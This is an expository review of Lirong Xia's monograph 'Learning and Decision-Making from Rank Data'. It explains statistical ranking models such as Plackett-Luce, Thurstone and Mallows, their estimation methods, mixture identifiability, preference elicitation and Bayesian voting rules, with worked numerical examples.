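# Lirong Xia's book Learning and Decision-Making from Rank Data

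## What the book covers and how it models rankings

*Learning and Decision-Making from Rank Data* (2019) is a short monograph by the computer scientist Lirong Xia on how to learn from rankings and how to turn them into decisions. Rank data are data in which people put alternatives in order, fully or in part, without giving them scores. The alternatives can be candidates in an election, films, commuting routes or kinds of sushi. Morgan & Claypool published the book in February 2019 in its series Synthesis Lectures on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. Springer now sells it, and Xia covers the ground in 143 pages plus front matter. There are eight chapters:

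1. Introduction
2. Statistical Models for Rank Data
3. Parameter Estimation Algorithms
4. The Rank-Breaking Framework (splitting each ranking into pairwise comparisons)
5. Mixture Models for Rank Data (populations that consist of several groups)
6. Bayesian Preference Elicitation (choosing whom to ask, and what)
7. Socially Desirable Group Decision-Making from Rank Data
8. Future Directions

According to the publisher's description, theorists in statistics and machine learning can use the book to learn how learning from rankings differs from learning from scores, practitioners can take algorithms from it, and graduate students or advanced undergraduates can use it as a textbook. Readers need to know basic probability, statistics and algorithms. Some knowledge of social choice, the theory of voting rules and other collective decisions, helps but is not necessary.

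According to Xia's *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned his doctorate in computer science at Duke University in 2011 under Vincent Conitzer and then spent two years at Harvard with David Parkes, his co-author on several papers about ranking models. He taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute from 2013 and moved to Rutgers University as a professor in September 2024.

### Why rankings need their own statistics

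A ranking contains less information than a set of scores. Someone who ranks a above b above c may find a and b almost equally good and c dreadful, or may love a and barely be able to tell b from c. The ranking is the same in both cases. Averaging the positions treats the gap between first and second as equal to the gap between second and third, although the rankings don't include the size of either gap.

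Rankings are also often incomplete. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) used 280 ballots from a 15-candidate election in which voters had ranked only some of the candidates. The researchers placed all unranked candidates below the ranked ones, in no particular order. This is a natural way to read such a ballot, but it assumes that the voter preferred every ranked candidate to every unranked one.

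The number of possible rankings is also a problem. With m alternatives there are m! rankings (m × (m − 1) × ... × 1), which is six for three alternatives, 3,628,800 for ten, and more than 1.3 trillion for fifteen. Marden's *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (2017) describes two extreme models. The uniform model makes all rankings equally likely and has no parameters to estimate. The saturated model gives every ranking its own probability, so it has m! − 1 free parameters. It fits any data perfectly but is impractical for ten alternatives. In a sushi survey that Azari Soufiani and his co-authors also used, 5,000 respondents ranked ten kinds, so well over 99% of the possible rankings could not have appeared.

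Every useful model falls between these two. It needs only a few parameters because it is based on assumptions about how people arrive at a ranking, and the models differ mainly in those assumptions.

### Random utility models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the basic idea in 1927. Each alternative has a fixed value, but a person who ranks it responds to that value plus some random noise. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, define the resulting random utility model in two steps. First, each alternative i independently draws a utility

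$$U_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where θ is the fixed value and ε the noise. Second, the alternatives line up from the highest utility to the lowest. Writing ≻ for "ranks above", the probability of a ranking is just the probability that the utilities fall in that order:

$$\Pr(a \succ b \succ c) = \Pr(U_a > U_b > U_c).$$

Adding the same amount to every θ changes no ranking, so only the differences between values matter.

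Random utility models improve on a model the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in the eighteenth century. He supposed that there is a true order and that a voter ranks each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. Azari Soufiani and colleagues point out two faults in this model. The probability p is the same whether two candidates are closely matched or very different, and because the pairwise judgements are independent, a voter can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Random utilities are real numbers, so ranking alternatives by them cannot produce such a cycle, and a voter will rarely reverse the order of two alternatives with very different values.

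The probability of a full ranking is hard to compute because it involves m nested integrals, and Zhao and Xia know of only one noise distribution that gives it a closed form.

### Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry

That choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, and the model it produces is the Plackett-Luce model. Give each alternative the weight λ = e^θ. Then

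$$\Pr(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \cdots \succ a_m) = \prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{\lambda_t}{\lambda_t + \lambda_{t+1} + \cdots + \lambda_m}.$$

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. The first alternative is chosen with probability proportional to its weight and removed, then the next is chosen in the same way from those that remain, until all are ranked. If a, b and c have weights 5, 3 and 2, a comes first with probability 1/2, and b then comes second with probability 3/5. According to Marden, Plackett presented it in 1975 as a model of a horse race.

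| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 5/10 × 3/5 | 0.300 |
| acb | 5/10 × 2/5 | 0.200 |
| bac | 3/10 × 5/7 | 0.214 |
| bca | 3/10 × 2/7 | 0.086 |
| cab | 2/10 × 5/8 | 0.125 |
| cba | 2/10 × 3/8 | 0.075 |

For two alternatives, the formula reduces to λ_a / (λ_a + λ_b), which is the Bradley-Terry model. In this example, alternative a has a 5/8 chance of beating b. The probabilities of the three rankings in the table that place a above b add up to the same value, 0.625. The weights therefore mean the same thing whether people rank all three alternatives or compare only two, which helps when the data are partial.

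The closed formula largely explains the model's popularity. Economists who study single choices rather than whole rankings use the model's formula for the top choice, which they call logit. In *Logit*, Train (2010) considers it by far the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice. Zhao and Xia list applications of random utility models in elections, crowdsourcing, marketing, health care and transport.

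The drawback is that the model assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on which others are available. In the example, the odds of a over b for first place are 5 to 3 whether or not c is included. Luce made a version of this property his axiom of choice in 1959. Marden illustrates it with soft drinks. The chance that Coke is someone's favourite among Coke, Pepsi, 7-up and Sprite must equal the chance that their favourite is a cola, times the chance that they prefer Coke to Pepsi. Yellott proved in 1977 that with three or more alternatives and independent noise of one common shape, only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom.

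The standard counterexample to Luce's model involves a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take the bus, so the two options have equal weights. The bus company then paints some of its buses red and leaves the others blue, and the analyst lists them as separate alternatives. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* shows that, with three equal weights, the probability of driving drops from 1/2 to 1/3. It should stay at 1/2, with the two buses sharing the rest, because the color of a bus should not affect whether anyone drives. Debreu raised this objection in 1960, as Blavatskyy (2023) recounts. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) note that empirical work on choice has since documented systematic violations of the model, of which Debreu's is the best known.

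The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent. Any independent noise with the same distribution for each alternative, Gumbel or otherwise, gives three alternatives with equal values a probability of one third each, by symmetry. But a commuter who doesn't want to take the bus one morning won't want to take it in either colour, so the noise on the two buses should be correlated. Thurstone's original proposal allowed correlated noise, which adds up to m(m − 1)/2 parameters.

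Plackett-Luce also builds a ranking in a particular direction, from best to worst. A ranking could equally well be built from the bottom up, by choosing the worst alternative first with probability proportional to 1/λ. Head to head, a would still beat b with probability 5/8, but the ranking bac would have probability 0.181 instead of 0.214. Marden shows that if a person's best-first and worst-first choices both obey Luce's axiom and always lead to the same probability for a given ranking, that person must be indifferent between all the alternatives. Anyone using the model therefore has to assume that rankings are formed from the top down, which suits a horse race better than a jury that starts by eliminating the weakest entries.

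### Thurstone's normal noise

Thurstone himself used the normal distribution, the ordinary symmetric bell curve. With independent noise of variance 1, the probability that a beats b is

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the curve is symmetric, it makes no difference whether one reads rankings from the top or from the bottom. It is also the natural choice if one thinks of the noise as the sum of many small influences. For longer rankings, though, there is no closed formula, and the analyst has to approximate.

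Marden suspects that in most experiments a less convenient noise distribution is not worth the trouble. He conjectures that all reasonable noise distributions give nearly the same choice probabilities, so one may as well use the most convenient, which he guesses is Gumbel. The running example supports this. If the values in the normal model are set so that a beats b with probability 0.625 and b beats c with probability 0.600, exactly as under Plackett-Luce, then a beats c with probability 0.716, compared with 0.714 under Plackett-Luce. Detecting that difference would take an enormous number of comparisons.

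Some evidence favors the normal model over Plackett-Luce. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted both models to random samples from the sushi survey and the election. With 10 rankings, they could not tell which model fitted better. With 50, the normal model fitted better on both datasets at the 95% confidence level, and it also better predicted rankings left out of the fitting. But their normal model estimated both a mean and a variance for each alternative, while Plackett-Luce has one parameter per alternative. So the gain may come less from the shape of the normal distribution than from the freedom to treat some kinds of sushi as more divisive than others. That freedom is still a good reason to go beyond Plackett-Luce if there are enough data to estimate the extra parameters.

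### The Mallows model

Distance-based models drop the values altogether and start from a central ranking. The best known is the Mallows model of 1957. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, give the probability of a ranking V, when the central ranking is W, as

$$\Pr(V) = \frac{\varphi^{K(V,W)}}{Z}.$$

Here K is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that V and W put in opposite orders, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The dispersion φ lies between 0 and 1. Values near 0 put almost all the probability on the central ranking, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely, as *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) explains.

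With abc as the centre, the rankings acb and bac each reverse one pair, bca and cab reverse two, and cba reverses all three. If φ = 0.5, the powers of φ are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which sum to 2.625. Dividing each by this sum gives abc a probability of 0.381, acb and bac 0.190 each, bca and cab 0.095 each, and cba 0.048.

The Mallows model gives the same probabilities as Condorcet's model with circular answers removed. Marden describes the procedure in general form. A judge compares every pair separately and gets each comparison right with probability 1/(1 + φ), here 2/3. If the answers form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge discards them all and starts again. All three answers are right with probability 8/27 and consistent with probability 21/27, so the probability of ending with the correct ranking is 8/21, or 0.381.

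This makes the model a good fit where a correct order plausibly exists and people make mistakes about it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) still uses it this way, treating the central ranking as the ground truth and observed rankings as noisy versions of it. The Kendall tau distance also makes Z easier to compute, because Z factors into a product of short sums, (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) and so on. In the example, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) notes that other common distances require summing all m! terms.

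Mallows shares the other weakness of Condorcet's model, which is that one parameter governs every pair. Neighbours in the central ranking therefore come out in the right order with the same probability, here 2/3 for both a over b and b over c. Plackett-Luce can make a almost certain to beat b while giving b and c equal chances against each other. Mallows also ignores where in the ranking a disagreement occurs, so acb and bac are equally likely, although only bac changes the winner. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* proposes a different distance that puts more weight on disagreements near the top, but notes that it is hard to say on principle which of the two distances is better.

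*Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) explains that the same φ produces relatively less disagreement as alternatives are added, which matters when using the model to generate test data. With three alternatives and φ = 0.5, a ranking reverses an average of 0.9 pairs relative to the central ranking, or 60% of the 1.5 expected if all rankings were equally likely. With ten alternatives, the average is 7.3 pairs, about a third of the 22.5 expected if all rankings were equally likely. Choosing the relative disagreement first and calculating φ from it keeps the level of disagreement comparable across different numbers of alternatives.

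Neither Mallows nor Plackett-Luce can describe a population split between two opposing rankings, because Mallows has a single central ranking and Plackett-Luce has a single set of weights. Marden gives the example of 55% of people ranking abc and 45% ranking cba, so that b is always second. Describing this pattern requires a mixture of two groups, each with its own model.

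## Estimating a model from rankings

A ranking model uses weights to assign probabilities to rankings. Estimation works backward from observed rankings to the weights, usually by finding the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which those rankings are most probable. Some methods compute this estimate directly, and others give up a little accuracy for speed.

### Maximum likelihood for Plackett-Luce

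Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of m alternatives is a series of m − 1 choices. Each choice adds one term to the log-likelihood: the logarithm of the chosen alternative's weight minus the logarithm of S, the total weight of the alternatives still available. Estimation is difficult because log S depends on several weights at once, so one cannot solve for each weight separately.

David Hunter's minorize-maximization algorithm of 2004 gets around this by replacing the logarithm of S with a straight line that touches it at the current weights. A logarithm curves downward, so the line lies above it everywhere else. Subtracting the line instead of the logarithm gives a simpler function that never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current weights. Moving to the peak of the simpler function therefore cannot lower the likelihood, and that peak has a formula:

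$$\lambda_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{choices with } i \text{ available}} \frac{1}{S}}$$

Here w is the number of rankings in which alternative i is not last. Suppose the true weights of a, b and c are 5, 3 and 2, as in the earlier example, and the rankings occur in exactly the proportions the model predicts. If we start from equal weights and rescale each update to a total of 10, the first update gives 4.66, 3.20 and 2.14, and the second gives 4.91, 3.06 and 2.03.

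The log-likelihood is concave in θ, the logarithm of the weight, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. But a maximum may not exist. If one alternative is first in every ranking, increasing its weight always improves the fit, so there is no finite estimate. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when, for every division of the alternatives into two groups, each group has a member ranked above some member of the other group in at least one ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that the same condition keeps the estimates finite in other random utility models when only the means are free.

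### Expectation-maximization for other noise

With normal noise, the likelihood has no closed form. Estimation would be easy if we could see each voter's utilities, so Azari Soufiani and colleagues designed an algorithm that fills in the missing utilities by sampling, re-estimates the means from them, and repeats.

For example, a voter might rank abc, with current utility guesses of 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3. The algorithm picks one alternative at random, say b, and draws a new utility for it from b's current normal distribution, restricted to values between −0.3 and 2.1 so that the ranking still holds. After many such draws for every voter, the algorithm performs the maximization step. If the variances are fixed, this step sets the mean for b to the average of b's sampled utilities across all voters.

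This flexibility makes estimation slow. On the 15-candidate election data, 100 rounds took 13.3 seconds per voter on a desktop computer, or about an hour for all 280 ballots. Fewer rounds may be enough if only the order of the alternatives matters. In simulations with five or ten alternatives, three rounds recovered the order in most cases.

A single peak is also no longer guaranteed when the variances are free, as they were in the normal model that fitted the sushi and election data better than Plackett-Luce. Missing the highest peak would have made the normal model look worse, so that comparison stands, but the estimates are less certain. Having few ballots is a separate problem. When the researchers refitted the election model, this time with fixed variances, on a random half of the 280 ballots, the Kendall correlation between the resulting order and the order from all the ballots averaged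 only a little over 0.4, which means nearly three in ten pairs of candidates were reversed.

### Breaking rankings into pairs

Rank-breaking avoids the full likelihood. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, split each ranking into pairwise comparisons and looked for weights that reproduce the frequencies of those comparisons. This is a method of moments, which sets the averages a model predicts equal to the averages in the data. With ten alternatives there are 45 pair frequencies and only nine free weights, so an exact match is usually impossible and the analyst has to settle for the closest one. One version, which Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, describe, minimizes

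$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left( F_{ij} - \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} \right)^2,$$

where F is the share of rankings that put i above j. Once the counting is done, the size of this problem depends on the number of alternatives and no longer on the number of rankings. The 2013 paper found the approach significantly faster than minorize-maximization.

However, the analyst has to decide which pairs to keep. It may seem natural to keep only neighbors, so that abc becomes "a over b" and "b over c". With weights 5, 3 and 2 and unlimited data, the choice has these effects:

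| Pair | True probability | All pairs | Winner against the rest | Adjacent pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
| b over c | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.584 |
| a over c | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.663 |

Using only adjacent pairs makes the alternatives look more alike than they are, and more data makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias. The bias comes from the top two places. When a comes first, b is second 3/5 of the time. When b comes first, a is second 5/7 of the time, because a is strong and rarely finishes last. Keeping only adjacent pairs therefore discards more of a's wins over b than of b's wins over a.

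Zhao and Xia worked out exactly which selections of pairs give a consistent estimator, one that converges to the true parameters. For Plackett-Luce, the analyst can use any set of positions and give each its own weight, but must compare the alternative in each chosen position with every alternative below it. For normal noise, and a broader class of symmetric distributions, only the full set of pairs with equal weights gives a consistent estimator. Comparing only winners with the rest is therefore consistent under Plackett-Luce but biased under normal noise, so an analyst has to choose the noise model before choosing the pairs. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) had already extended the method of moments beyond Plackett-Luce.

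Zhao and Xia also replaced the matching of frequencies with a composite marginal likelihood:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \kappa_{ij}\, w_{ij} \ln p_{ij}(\theta).$$

Here κ measures how often i beats j among the pairs kept, p is the model's probability of that result, and w is a weight the analyst chooses. The formula treats the pairs as if they came from separate people, which ignores the fact that anyone who ranks a over b and b over c must also rank a over c. This loses some precision, but the estimator remains consistent if the selection of positions is safe, w is the same for "i over j" as for "j over i", and the weighted pairs link all the alternatives.

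In simulations with ten alternatives and normal noise, composite likelihood was faster and more accurate than the method of moments. For Plackett-Luce on large datasets, it was more accurate but slower than an earlier rank-breaking method, and faster but less accurate than a near-exact likelihood method.

### Mixtures and identifiability

Suppose half of a population ranks abc and the other half ranks cba. Every pair then splits 50-50, as it would in a population that is indifferent between all three. Someone who asks each person to compare just one pair cannot tell the divided population from the indifferent one, however many people answer. Full rankings would distinguish them, because b is second every time in the divided population and only a third of the time in the indifferent one.

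Breaking full rankings into pairs discards that evidence. For a single Plackett-Luce model fitted to equal numbers of abc and cba rankings, all-pairs estimation gives three equal weights, while maximum likelihood gives b about 1.41 times the weight of each of the others. Both estimators are consistent when the model is correct, but it is wrong here, and neither set of weights describes anyone in the population.

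A mixture of k Plackett-Luce models gives each group its own weights and its own share α of the population:

$$\Pr(V) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \alpha_r \Pr\nolimits_{\text{PL}}\!\left(V \mid \theta^{(r)}\right).$$

The mixture is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of rankings, apart from swapping the names of the groups. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved three results for full rankings of m alternatives:

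- For any m ≥ 2 and any k ≥ (m + 1)/2, the mixture is not identifiable.
- For k = 2 and any m ≥ 4, the mixture is identifiable.
- For any m ≥ 6 and any k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, the mixture is generically identifiable, which means that the parameters for which it fails have measure zero. (The brackets round down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial.)

The proof of the negative result uses groups that differ only in how much they like one alternative, a. With three alternatives and two groups, each group likes b and c equally. The rankings then show only how often a comes first, second or third, which gives two free numbers, but the mixture has three unknowns: the size of one group and a's weight in each group.

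For example, suppose half the people in one population give *a* 20% of the total weight and the other half give it 80%. In another population, 24 people in 35 give *a* 28% and the other 11 give it 98%. In both, *a* comes first 50% of the time, second 22.2% and last 27.8%, and each of the six rankings is as likely in one population as in the other. No sample of rankings could therefore show whether the population is split evenly or about 69 to 31.

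Such coincidences make a model non-identifiable even if they are rare, so the generic result is useful. With ten alternatives, mixtures of six or more groups are not strictly identifiable, but mixtures of up to 24 groups are generically identifiable. Even then, two mixtures may make such similar predictions that no realistic sample would distinguish them.

Gormley and Murphy fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. With five candidates, identifiability fails for three or more groups, and the generic result requires at least six alternatives. Zhao and colleagues warned that quite different blocs might fit the ballots equally well. They did not find any, so Gormley and Murphy's blocs may be real, but a good fit alone cannot establish that.

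Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extended the analysis to people who rank only their favorites, rank a small subset, or pick one alternative from a subset. Suppose the data consist of top lists of up to l₁ alternatives and rankings of subsets of up to l₂, with l₂ set to 1 if there are no subset rankings. A mixture of k groups is not identifiable if k ≥ (l₁ + l₂ + 1)/2. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore cannot identify a mixture of two groups, as in the example of opposite rankings, and neither can top-two lists alone.

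Together, though, the two are enough. With at least four alternatives, a mixture of two groups is identifiable from any of these:

- top-three lists
- top-two lists plus pairwise comparisons
- choices from all subsets of two, three and four alternatives
- rankings of all subsets of four

The 2019 paper also gave consistent method-of-moments algorithms for two groups that use either top-two lists with pairs or choices from subsets. It left strict identifiability for three or more groups open.

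### Speed, accuracy and current practice

Most methods for fitting a mixture alternate between two steps. They calculate the probability that each ranking came from each group, then re-estimate each group's weights, counting each ranking in proportion to the probability that it came from that group. Any of the Plackett-Luce estimators can do the second step, so mixtures are useful for comparing them.

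Nguyen and Zhang made this comparison and added their own version, based on Luce spectral ranking, a method that Maystre and Grossglauser published in 2015. In spectral ranking, a walker moves between alternatives. Each time someone chose j while i was available, the walker's rate of moving from i to j goes up by 1/S. The share of time the walker spends at each alternative becomes that alternative's new weight. In the example with weights 5, 3 and 2 and perfect data, one round from equal weights recovers them exactly. With real data, repeated rounds converge to the maximum likelihood estimate.

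Nguyen and Zhang fitted mixtures to 80% of the rankings in each dataset and scored the mixtures on the rest. The scores below are log-likelihoods per ranking, so higher (less negative) is better. The last row, added for comparison, is the score for treating all rankings as equally likely.

| Estimator for each group | Sushi, 10 kinds | Irish election (Meath), 14 candidates | Films, 100 titles |
|---|---|---|---|
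| Spectral ranking | −13.64 (12 min) | −23.65 (25 min) | −325.9 (3.2 hours) |
| Composite likelihood | −14.00 (25 sec) | −23.89 (8 min) | −329.6 (7.6 hours) |
| Method of moments | −13.77 (8 min) | −23.69 (8.3 hours) | −331.5 (137 hours) |
| Minorize-maximization | −13.77 (20 min) | −23.63 (19 hours) | timed out |
| All rankings equally likely | −15.10 | −25.19 | −363.7 |

On the sushi data, composite likelihood achieved three quarters of spectral ranking's improvement over the last row in about a thirtieth of the time. That makes it a good choice for a quick look at a short list of alternatives. With 100 films it was less accurate and also slower, because its optimization time grows roughly with the cube of the number of alternatives.

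Small differences in the table deserve some caution. Spectral ranking and minorize-maximization are meant to produce the same estimate, but their sushi scores differ by 0.13, probably because the runs ended at different local maxima. The film rankings are also partly artificial, because nobody ranked 100 films. The researchers used an algorithm to fill in missing ratings, then sorted the results.

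The shortcuts of 2013 to 2018 were developed mainly because maximum likelihood was slow, which is largely no longer true for Plackett-Luce. In 2023, Nguyen and Zhang called spectral ranking the method of choice for maximum likelihood in this model. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) study models that predict a ranking from the features of a person or case. They describe minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood, as the typical way to fit Plackett-Luce. They suggest recovering the weights with Newman's 2023 improvement of an old algorithm by Zermelo when separate classifiers have already produced a probability for each pair.

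Thies and colleagues found that popular models of this kind are often poorly calibrated, so rankings that a model gives a 30% chance may not occur 30% of the time. If the cause is a wrong assumption about how people form rankings, computing the maximum likelihood estimate faster will not improve the calibration.

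## Choosing questions and making a group decision

Estimation starts from rankings already collected. Collecting them takes money and people's time, so the choice of questions matters. Once the model is fitted, the group still has to make a decision.

### Choosing the next question

Bayesian preference elicitation, the choice of whom to ask and what, works as a loop. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters. For each available question, the analyst calculates how likely each answer is and how much it would sharpen the distribution. The analyst then asks the question with the best ratio of expected information to cost, updates the distribution, and repeats until the budget runs out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, write the choice as

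$$h^* = \arg\max_h \frac{E[G(\pi \mid h)] - G(\pi)}{w(h)},$$

where h is a question put to a particular person, w(h) is its cost, π is the current distribution, and G measures how much information a distribution contains.

Two standard choices for G come from the theory of experimental design. D-optimality reduces the total volume of uncertainty about the parameters, and E-optimality reduces uncertainty in the direction where it is greatest. Both can spend questions on parameters that make no difference to the ranking. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, proposed a measure based on the pair whose order is least certain:

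$$G = \min_{i \neq j} \frac{|\text{mean}(\theta_i - \theta_j)|}{\text{sd}(\theta_i - \theta_j)}.$$

Suppose the least certain pair is a and b, with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so that G is 0.5. Comparing a with b costs 0.94 cents and should cut the standard deviation to 0.25, which raises G to 0.8 if the gap stays the same. Ranking a, b and c costs 1.41 cents and should cut the standard deviation to 0.22, which raises G to 0.91. The ranking provides more information, but the comparison raises G more for each cent spent (0.32 against 0.29), so the analyst asks for the comparison.

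The 2013 model also uses attributes of people and alternatives, such as a respondent's age and the price of a kind of sushi. This means one person's answers give information about similar people, and the analyst can choose whom to ask. In simulations where people largely shared the same values, E-optimality and the new measure recovered the common order better than asking people at random, which did better than D-optimality. Few of these differences were statistically significant, even at the 90% level. No method recovered the common order well on the sushi data, which the researchers attribute to sushi tastes being mostly personal.

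### What a question costs

Zhao and colleagues let the analyst choose the type of question as well as the person. To estimate costs, they timed 408 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, as they ranked New York hotels described by guest rating, price and two travel times. Ranking a full list took about 5.3 seconds per hotel. With ten hotels on the screen, ranking the top k took about 32 seconds plus 1.4 seconds for each place. Most of the time probably went on reading the descriptions, which workers had to do however many places they filled. At the workers' average pay of $3.16 an hour, the researchers' formulas give these costs:

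| Question | Cost | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two hotels | 0.9 cents | 1 |
| Pick the best of ten | 2.9 cents | 9 |
| Rank all ten | 4.7 cents | 45 |

The researchers then simulated a hiring decision. Five people had to choose among ten candidates, and the system could question only 20 of their colleagues. It started with 50 random pairwise comparisons and had 90 cents to spend on the three types of question in the table. The researchers ran 400 trials and measured how far the estimated chances of winning were from the true ones.

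D-optimality, E-optimality and a version of the 2013 measure performed about equally well, and all beat random questions. With 85 cents spent, the error was 15% lower under the 2013-style measure than under random questioning. Reaching a given accuracy with that measure cost 20% to 23.5% less, depending on the voting rule. D-optimality almost always selected questions requesting a full ranking, and none of the three often selected questions requesting only the best of ten. Random questioning did include that type, so part of the saving probably came from avoiding a poor type of question.

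The simulated colleagues' answers followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and this favors long rankings. Real people may take less care over eighth and ninth place than over first, and the hotel study measured how quickly people answered but not how accurately. The method also picks each question without considering later ones. Zhao and colleagues note that this can be arbitrarily worse than planning several questions together.

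### From a fitted model to a decision

In the hiring simulation, the final output is a lottery in which each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their expected score under a voting rule. The Borda count, one such rule, gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them. A candidate's expected Borda score is therefore the sum of their probabilities of beating each of the others. If candidates a, b and c have Plackett-Luce weights of 5, 3 and 2, a's expected score is 0.625 + 0.714 = 1.339. The three expected scores add up to 3, so a wins 45% of the time.

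In 2014, Azari Soufiani and colleagues set out a more general way to get from a model to a decision. The analyst specifies a statistical model, a prior, the set of possible decisions, and a loss function L(θ, d), which measures how bad decision d would be if θ were the truth. The Bayesian estimator picks the decision with the lowest expected loss:

$$d^* = \arg\min_d \sum_\theta \Pr(\theta \mid \text{data})\, L(\theta, d).$$

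Maximum likelihood is the special case with a uniform prior, where the decision is a guess at θ itself and all wrong guesses are equally bad. For the Mallows model, it gives the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. If the group needs only a winner, mistakes lower in the ranking don't matter, so a more suitable loss is 0 if the chosen alternative is truly the best and 1 otherwise. The estimator then picks the alternative most likely to be the best, as Young proposed in 1988.

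These two rules can disagree. Suppose three people rank abc and two rank bca. Under the Mallows model with a uniform prior, the central ranking has these probabilities:

| Central ranking | Disagreements with the votes | Probability if φ = 0.5 | Probability if φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 0.554 | 0.309 |
| acb | 9 | 0.017 | 0.101 |
| bac | 5 | 0.277 | 0.247 |
| bca | 6 | 0.139 | 0.198 |
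| cab | 10 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| cba | 11 | 0.004 | 0.065 |

The most probable ranking is abc in both columns, so the Kemeny rule elects a. At φ = 0.5, a is also the most probable winner, with probability 0.571 against 0.416 for b. At φ = 0.8, b is the more probable winner, with 0.445 against 0.410 for a, because b comes first in both the second and third most probable rankings. The most probable winner changes from a to b at φ ≈ 0.68, where a voter judging a single pair would be right about 59% of the time.

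The loss function can also change the winner. In *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules* (2016), Xia considers a loss equal to the number of alternatives truly better than the chosen one, and applies it to a version of Condorcet's model in which the true pairwise comparisons may form a cycle. In this model, if x beats y by w votes, x is truly better with probability 1/(1 + φ^w). With the same five votes and φ = 0.6, a has a 39% chance of being better than both others, and b has a 35% chance. But the expected number of alternatives better than a is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for b. So a is the better choice for a group that cares only about picking the best, and b is the better choice for a group that would be nearly as happy with second best.

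### Bayesian estimators as voting rules

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties a fair rule should have. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who cast which vote, and neutrality means that the alternatives' names make no difference. Under monotonicity, raising a winner in someone's ranking cannot make it lose. The Condorcet criterion requires that an alternative that beats every other by majority vote is the sole winner. Azari Soufiani and colleagues and Xia tested several estimators against these axioms and studied how hard they are to compute:

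| Rule | First three axioms | Condorcet criterion | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | yes | yes | NP-hard |
| Most probable winner, Mallows | yes | only at low φ | NP-hard |
| Most probable winner, Condorcet's model | yes | no | fast |
| Fewest better alternatives, Condorcet's model | yes | only if φ ≤ 1/(m − 1) | fast |

NP-hard means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases as the number of alternatives grows.

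The 2014 paper proved that the Mallows estimator can violate the Condorcet criterion when φ is above 0.707, and left lower values open. Xia found the exact condition. With m alternatives, the estimator always meets the criterion if and only if

$$\varphi + \varphi^2 + \cdots + \varphi^{m-1} \le 1.$$

To see why, suppose a beats every other alternative by majority. Any ranking with b first can be changed by moving a to the top and placing b among the rest where it adds the fewest disagreements with the votes. If a was in position i, the new ranking has at least i − 1 fewer disagreements, so the old one is at most φ^(i−1) times as probable. At most m − 1 rankings with b first lead to the same new ranking, one for each position a could have had. Their combined probability is therefore at most φ + φ² + ... + φ^(m−1) times that of the new ranking. If this sum is no more than 1, b is no more likely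 than a to be ranked first. The largest φ that meets this condition is about 0.618 for three alternatives and falls toward 0.5 as more are added.

Xia also proved that no Bayesian estimator, whatever its model and loss function, can meet a stricter version of the criterion. Under this version, if some alternatives never lose a head-to-head vote, the winners must be exactly those alternatives. Suppose a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c. The winners should then be a and b. But Xia shows that an estimator meeting the strict criterion must assign equal expected loss to any two alternatives that tie. All three alternatives would then have equal expected loss, so c would also win, which contradicts the criterion. Several known voting rules meet the strict criterion and so cannot be Bayesian estimators, including maximin, which picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is least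 bad.

Neutrality is easier to guarantee. A Bayesian estimator treats all alternatives alike if its model and loss function do. Conversely, any neutral Bayesian estimator can be derived from such a model and loss function.

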